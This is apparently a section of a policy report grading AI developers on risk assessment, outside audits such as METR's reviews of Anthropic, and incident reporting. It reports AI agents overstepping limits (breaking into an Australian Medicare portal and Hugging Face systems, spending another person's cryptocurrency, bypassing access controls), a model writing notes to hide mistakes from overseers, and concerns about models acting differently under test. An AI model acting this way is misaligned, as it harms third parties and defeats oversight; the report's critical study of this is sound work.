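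A second objection is that tests may underestimate what models can do. The usual remedy, elicitation, is to give a model tools, time, repeated attempts and good instructions to bring out its full abilities. For some hacking challenges, OpenAI counted how often GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in twelve attempts, and Meta allowed Muse Spark up to 30 attempts. More thinking time does not always help. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cybersecurity tests in Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, so testing only that mode would have underestimated its abilities.

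Even careful developers limit the effort they put into testing. In the RNA design task for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the model one million tokens (the units of text that models process), worth about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. Human participants could spend two or three hours on the task, which costs far more if the person is a specialist. OpenAI acknowledges the problem by treating its capability results as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a score just under a threshold offers little reassurance.

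Some tests have become too easy. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one hacking benchmark on the first attempt, and Anthropic said that recent models had nearly exhausted tests of this type. A test can't show which new models are more dangerous once they all get nearly full marks.

Test results have influenced some release decisions. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released it after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". However, the most serious criticism, that the results make no difference to what companies do, fits Grok 4.1 well.

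Developers also respond to doubts about their tests by taking precautions. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help an attacker, so it treated the model as high-risk. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had reached CB-1, and applied the CB-1 safeguards anyway. At CB-2, though, Anthropic has treated its models as below the threshold while admitting doubt. Weak tests are tolerable when doubt leads to stronger safeguards, but much less so when a company needs them to show that a model has not crossed a more dangerous threshold.

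### Before training, after release and after updates

The public record of testing is strongest around the day a model is released. An assessment before training would have to predict what a model will be able to do, and the frameworks mostly deal with models that already exist. OpenAI's highest threshold, for example, requires safeguards during development, but only once a model has reached that level. All five companies signed commitments in Seoul that call for assessment before training only "as appropriate", which is too weak to count as a stated policy here.

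Anthropic has made the clearest commitment to reporting on models after release. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, and on internal models whose risks are significantly greater than those it has already covered. In each report, Anthropic weighs the evidence about capabilities, threats and safeguards together, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It can redact sensitive material from the public version but must disclose each redaction. The August 2026 report contained the less favourable view of misalignment that Anthropic repeated in the September system card, so the process has changed at least one published conclusion.

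Most of the five developers now run new tests when they update a model. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, even though it was less capable than the company's best models, and assessed Claude Opus 5 in July. Google DeepMind ran new tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but referred readers to its Gemini 3 Pro report for many of the details. It also changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety evaluations and described the changes in the model's documentation.

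Developers have become more open about risk, but a company can still publish a detailed account of its tests for weapons-related capabilities while disclosing little about how it built the model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The largest gaps were in information about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release.

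### Adoption levels

For the levels below, a risk assessment must include a judgement about the model's risk, and a published assessment must also give the reasons for accepting that risk. xAI therefore gets level 1 for pre-deployment assessment, because of its framework, and level 0 for publishing one. Meta rises to level 2 on both in 2026 because of its report on Muse Spark. Any published test for a severe danger counts as a dangerous capability evaluation, so all five developers reach level 2 by the end of 2025. Repeating such tests for a new version counts as reassessing an update, and Meta has no clear example of this.

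Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published alignment strategies, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought none of the three had an explicit plan for keeping much more powerful AI safe. A company counts as having published its views on AGI risk if its own documents discuss how people could lose control of AI. At the end of 2025, Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but by mid-2026 it also covered loss of control.

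No developer reaches level 3. Outside testers have supported particular findings but have not confirmed any company's whole assessment. In the table, each set of three numbers shows how many of the five developers are at levels 1, 2 and 3; the rest are at level 0. An asterisk marks a practice that California's SB 53 has required of large developers since January 2026.

| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | State in May 2023 | End of 2025 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Late 2026 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) |
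|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment* | 98.0% | In use at individual labs | 2 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations* | 98.0% | Under way at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 0 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 |
| Evaluations after deployment | 97.3% | Unclear | 4 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Risk assessment before training | 94.1% | No public information | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
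| Publishing an alignment strategy | 89.7% | Essays by OpenAI and Anthropic | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Publishing risk assessments* | 86.5% | System cards from OpenAI | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 0 |
| Publishing views on AGI risk | 86.3% | Essays by OpenAI and Anthropic | 0 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 |
| Repeating the assessment for updated models* | 80.4% | Unclear | 0 / 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 0 |

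## Do outsiders audit the models and the companies?

When a developer runs and interprets its own tests, everyone else has to trust a company that wants to sell the model. Almost all respondents to the 2023 survey endorsed third-party model audits and external red teaming, and 94.1% wanted outside scrutiny to increase as models become more capable. Large majorities also supported publishing the results of that scrutiny (89.5%), auditing companies' governance (86.5%), and giving independent researchers access to deployed models (84.3%). Only 59.0% wanted researchers from rival labs to examine powerful models before release.

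Outsiders now test many leading models, but developers largely decide what those testers can see and publish. Audits of whole AI companies, similar to financial audits, are still mostly at the planning stage.

### Four things that people call an audit

Red teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A failed attack proves little about the model's safety, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

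Government institutes and private contractors also measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave, usually before release. Reviewers of a company's risk report instead check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. An audit of the whole company would also examine how it makes decisions, secures its systems and uses its own models.

| Kind of assessment | Usual access | Who pays | Who may publish | Does release wait? |
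|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The same as a customer's, occasionally internal systems | Usually the developer | Usually the developer, in a system card | Only if the developer chooses |
| Test by an institute or contractor | An early version of the model, sometimes its written reasoning and internal documents | Governments for the institutes; donors or the developer for others | Depends on a contract that is usually confidential | Only if the developer chooses |
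| Review of a risk report | The unredacted report and answers to questions | Donors, in the case of METR | The reviewer, subject to redactions and until recently a veto | No |
| Audit of the whole company | Internal systems, records and staff | Not settled | The auditor, with secrets removed | No general rule yet |

### Red teams and outside tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessment as of December 2025. Dreksler had also worked on the 2023 survey. The review found that most evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, while a few received early or privileged access. System cards often omitted the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Companies also updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

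Some red teams have since had much deeper access to companies' internal systems. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, METR published an account of a similar exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.

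The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. In some cases the institutes could read internal documents and a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google said in November 2025 that it had given the UK institute early access to Gemini 3. These tests are voluntary, and a bad result doesn't oblige a company to delay a model's release.

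OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. A rival has the expertise to find faults and little reason to overlook them. It also has an interest in learning its competitor's secrets, which may be one reason the survey's respondents were so divided. The models tested were already on the market, so the exchange posed less commercial risk than the practice in the survey, which would give a competitor's researchers access before release.

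### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The most detailed public examples of outside scrutiny are METR's reviews of Anthropic's own arguments about risk. The first review covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that this risk was very low, though not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. Anthropic released the report and METR's assessment together to practice for requirements that its policy might later impose.

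METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. From 20 August, a small METR team read the unredacted report, an internal critique and sample data from earlier tests. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

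One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR did not accuse the company of hiding anything.

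METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. In March 2026 it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, with more reservations. METR's main worry, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was that the model might behave better when it recognised that it was being tested. METR was also unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

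METR acknowledged that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

The sharpest criticism came in May 2026, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

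Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never answered the question directly. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

These reviews found faults in Anthropic's reasoning but did not overturn its main conclusions. METR went a little further in its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

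The terms of publication have also changed. Anthropic could have vetoed either of the two reviews that METR published in spring 2026, but it had allowed METR to say publicly that they were under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly lightweight review, for which the three METR researchers saw only the internal report. Anthropic also had a veto over this review. It made no redactions, and none of the researchers' conclusions changed while the company checked the text.

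In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the METR team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

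### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic did most of this voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, introduced Risk Reports and a section on having outsiders review them. As the policy stood in July, a full external review is compulsory only when two conditions hold:

- the report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research;
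- the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic has not judged that any of its models has crossed that threshold, so the requirement has not yet applied. Because Anthropic makes that judgment itself, it controls the main trigger for its own compulsory review.

If the duty applies, Anthropic must give outside reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board. It can withhold material only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it, not just because the material is sensitive. It will ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. These terms are better than those METR had in the spring.

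The outside review would not necessarily delay a model's release. Anthropic does not tie its Risk Reports to releases, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board considers a report.

Version 3.2, effective 29 April 2026, authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The trust is separate from Anthropic's management and elects most of the company's board. It had not requested a review of the August 2026 report by the time that report was published, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should request one next time. METR did review two sections of the report, under separate arrangements.

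### A pilot at four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, looking only at the risk that AI agents working inside a developer might begin operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them very hard to stop.

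Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on which confidential details could be made public. Finally, METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

This was an advance because the assessment covered models in internal use and did not depend on a product launch. But any company could withdraw before it approved the release of its information, so one that disliked its private report could have left without the public learning that it had taken part. xAI is not among the four companies named in the published report, and it may have declined, withdrawn or never been invited.

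### How practice compares with the proposed standard

Brundage and colleagues want something more demanding, which they call a frontier AI audit. A third party with deep and secure access to non-public information would rigorously verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

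They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- Level 1 corresponds to the best practice at the end of 2025, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 involves more access, less reliance on what the company says, and a broader look at the organisation. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

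The paper counts METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first audits at Level 1. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so this classification is not entirely independent, but it seems fair. METR saw confidential material but couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models.

Employee-like access could bring Anthropic closer to Level 2, since evaluators inside a company can follow decisions and speak to staff instead of waiting for documents. But the range of risks is still narrow, as METR's published reviews focus mainly on misaligned behaviour and automated research. In May, METR said it lacked the expertise to judge automation in fields such as biological weapons or cybersecurity. A full audit at this standard would need several organisations with different skills.

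Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Those facts can change before a review is even published. Anthropic's August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July, and the company had released more capable ones before METR's review of the report appeared in November.

### New duties to hire auditors

Until recently, the law required little outside auditing. California requires large developers to disclose what role outside evaluators played but does not require them to use any. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions. Of the five companies, only Meta has not signed the chapter.

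According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A federal initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has an earlier deadline. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. SpaceX owns xAI, so the agreement covers all five scored developers. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditor deadline. Hiring an auditor will therefore show little until the companies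 disclose what the auditor can see, test and publish.

### Can outsiders do the job?

METR's critics doubt its independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close ties to the company and too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

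Anthropic's policy deals with some of these conflicts. In a compulsory review, the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The policy still allows friendships and shared offices.

METR's account of its four-company pilot supports part of the criticism. METR needs good relations with the companies, and this made it slower to contest redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which is evidence against the idea that METR writes only what the company wants. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. METR can embarrass a developer, but it cannot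 make the developer fix a problem or hold back a model.

Auditors' funding creates another conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. METR has philanthropic support and announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026. Accenture's role is more commercial. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it helps businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in businesses trusting AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

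Confidentiality is a harder problem, because deeper access gives an evaluator more evidence that it cannot share. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much of the reasoning they can't check.

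Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets will be a more attractive target.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February report began on 6 March and appeared on 8 May, about twice the 30 days set out in Anthropic's policy. The review did not cover the newer Claude Mythos Preview. If every large developer needs an annual audit, the number of auditors will have to grow quickly, and inexperienced auditors could end up checking only for formal compliance. Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises financial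 auditors in the United States.

### Adoption levels

For the levels below, a model audit means an independent body examined a model before release with access the public lacked. Anthropic and OpenAI reach level 3 because METR has published evidence of such tests at both. Google DeepMind has reported outside tests of its models. Meta and xAI have only made commitments, both through the Accord and xAI also through the EU code.

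External red teaming includes attacks on the systems that monitor a model, so Anthropic and OpenAI reach level 3 in 2026 because of METR's exercises. Meta gets level 1 for its 2023 White House commitment. For publishing results, level 3 means the outsiders have also stated whether redactions removed anything important, as METR did for all four companies in its pilot.

Anthropic is the only developer with a rating for increasing scrutiny, because its policy ties compulsory review to a model's capability. It also promises a roughly annual third-party check on whether it followed its own procedures, which counts as a stated policy on governance audits. To meet the standard for researcher access, developers need only let independent researchers use deployed models through an ordinary paid interface or download them. The tests that developers ran on each other's models in 2025 do not count towards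 the practice of scrutiny by rival labs, because the survey statement concerns unreleased models.

The counts in the table are minimums because developers often keep the details of outside tests confidential. The remaining developers are at level 0 or unclear. No practice has a legal mark yet because the Illinois audits don't start until 2028.

| Practice | Agreed in 2023 | State in May 2023 | End of 2025 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) | Late 2026 (levels 1 / 2 / 3) |
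|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 98.0% | OpenAI had commissioned tests of GPT-4 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 2 |
| External red teaming | 98.0% | Red teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, not all external | 1 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Scrutiny that grows with capability | 94.1% | Unclear | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Publishing the results of outside scrutiny | 89.5% | Summary in GPT-4's system card | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 4 |
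| Governance audits | 86.5% | Proposed in the literature | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Researcher access to deployed models | 84.3% | Commercial access at some labs | 0 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 0 |
| Scrutiny by rival labs before release | 59.0% | Unclear | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

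## Do developers report incidents and notify governments?

Outside testers examine a developer's models at intervals and by arrangement, so governments and other developers usually depend on the company to tell them when something goes wrong between tests. In the 2023 survey, more than nine in ten respondents wanted labs to report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other, and to share security information across the industry. Fewer wanted labs to notify governments before large training runs or releases, and fewer still wanted them to give other labs the same notice.

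Developers are now legally required to report some incidents, but mostly those that have caused severe harm. Of the five scored developers, only OpenAI is known to publish a running list of its own models' misbehaviour. It started the list after another company discovered one serious case and outside researchers published a second.

### Where labs stood in 2023

Schuett and colleagues could not find any lab that had said publicly how far it reported safety incidents. The statement they put to respondents was broad, covering near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and setting no minimum severity. It suggested an incident database as one way to report these events.

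Participants in a workshop held during the survey said labs might hold back because what they disclosed about their risks could become evidence in a lawsuit, and because antitrust law might discourage competitors from cooperating. Lab staff were also less supportive than others of notifying governments before deployment. Their mean score was 0.5, compared with 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for civil society, but with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

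### What the law now requires

Three sets of rules cover incidents at the largest developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (not in force until January 2027) and the EU's code of practice. The code explains how its signatories can meet the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches |
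| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Who is told | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly report from 2028 | No routine publication |
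| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's shorter reporting deadline is one of the main differences from California's law, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The reporting period also starts earlier, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Both states require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. New York's regulator may pass reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The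 higher fine for repeat violations also applies to a failure to report (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

These laws cover far less than the survey statement did. Under SB 53, catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A near miss hurts nobody, so it can qualify only under the last of California's categories, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and a regulator may never hear about the cases the developer leaves out.

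California's rules also keep most of the information from the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may share the reports with the legislature or the federal government, but under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers reported in the law's first year.

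### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had reached both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported. Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, later tabled in parliament, allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) to reconstruct what happened:

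- 19 June: an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia.
- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
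- 11 September: the agency's security team found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirmed that the flaw existed.
- 19 September: by about this date, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute had learned of the breach.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said the company had taken far too long to say anything (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

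OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the breach. The company took up to 54 days to find and record what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell the agency. During those 83 days, Services Australia did not know that anyone could run commands on its server without a password.

OpenAI arguably followed the 2023 statement, because it reported an accident to a government body and the statement set no deadline. But it sent the report to an inbox meant for the public, and the officials responsible for cybersecurity and AI safety learned of the accident only later. Respondents who endorsed reporting to "appropriate state actors" probably expected something faster and more direct.

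The legal deadlines would have been of limited help. California's deadline probably never started, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's law would have set a deadline of 15 August, but it was not yet in force. The EU code comes closest, with a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches that would have expired on 17 August, but it is doubtful that the code covers an internal model attacking a computer in Australia. Even where these rules apply, they require the developer to report to its own regulator, not to the foreign government whose system was attacked.

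All three deadlines also depend on when the developer notices an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so the first 54 days would not have counted against OpenAI. A developer that does a poor job of monitoring its training runs therefore gets more time to report.

Publicising a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps other attackers, so OpenAI had a reason to contact the agency privately and not announce the breach in August. That does not explain why it waited until September to send the email.

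### What developers have published

OpenAI's public reporting grew out of two embarrassing incidents. In July 2026, it disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and broken into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it several weeks later (Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026)). In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for disclosing future cases (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

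Those rules appeared on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The process, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe it, works like this:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams.
2. The company places the case on one of three tracks. It publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve third parties, take longer.
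3. Employees who think a case should be public but have been overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

Legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the release of details. A breach like the one in Australia would probably go on the slowest track, so the framework provides for fast disclosure mainly when an incident affected nobody outside OpenAI. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the framework is also voluntary and that the company can still keep cases to itself.

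By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them only months later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, on 26 June, a model in testing found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish its task. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, a model got around access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model grading its work did not consistently treat this as a problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October that the company would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

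Several of the published cases are near misses of the kind the survey described. For example, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes instructing its future self to hide mistakes from the people overseeing it. California's category for deceptive models might cover this, but only if the notes showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published the case without having to decide whether it met that threshold.

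Other developers mostly publish accounts of what customers did with their models. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about 30 organisations. OpenAI and Google's threat intelligence team publish similar reports. These are useful to defenders, but they cover misuse by outsiders, not accidents inside the companies.

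Developers also explain failures that the public has already noticed. In 2025 xAI apologised for antisemitic posts by its Grok chatbot and blamed a change to its code, while OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. Neither company had much choice about acknowledging these failures. Anthropic was more open when it cited incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations in its September 2026 system card, but that document describes a new model and is not a regular incident report.

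OpenAI searched its old training runs and published some of what it found, so its 19 cases do not show that its models misbehave more than other developers' models. A developer with no published cases may have had none, may not have searched for any, or may not have told anyone about them.

### Notice of training runs and releases

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the closest the United States came to registering training runs. It required companies to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing training of models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. They also had to report how they protected the models' weights and what their red teams had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump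 revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House remained in place after the order was revoked, as Wang and colleagues note, but they did not include registering training runs.

The EU's AI Act now contains the nearest equivalent. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, or once the developer knows that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so they will often know before training ends. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but not to publish the notices.

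California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months by default. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous unreleased model, but they are also exempt from public records requests.

The practice of notifying governments before deployment has spread mainly through testing, since an institute that receives early access to a model learns that it is coming. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. However, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI do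 not guarantee notice of every model or leave time for the government to respond.

Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter must also give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models no later than the model's release, so the office could receive the report on the same day as a public launch.

Governments can now act on what they learn. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Giving early notice might let a company avoid such a late intervention, but it might also give a government time to block a launch. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to commit to telling the authorities whenever a model crosses one of the company's risk thresholds.

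### What developers tell each other

The main channel between competitors is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, days after promising the White House that they would create or join a forum for sharing safety information. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

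- vulnerabilities, such as ways of defeating a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to misuse or gain unauthorised access to models;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could threaten national security or public safety.

The agreement goes slightly beyond the survey statement, which mentioned only threat intelligence and security incidents. It does not clearly cover accidents in which a model misbehaves without an attacker, and it doesn't require members to announce a release. The exchanges are confidential, so the public doesn't know how much information members share. xAI did not sign the agreement.

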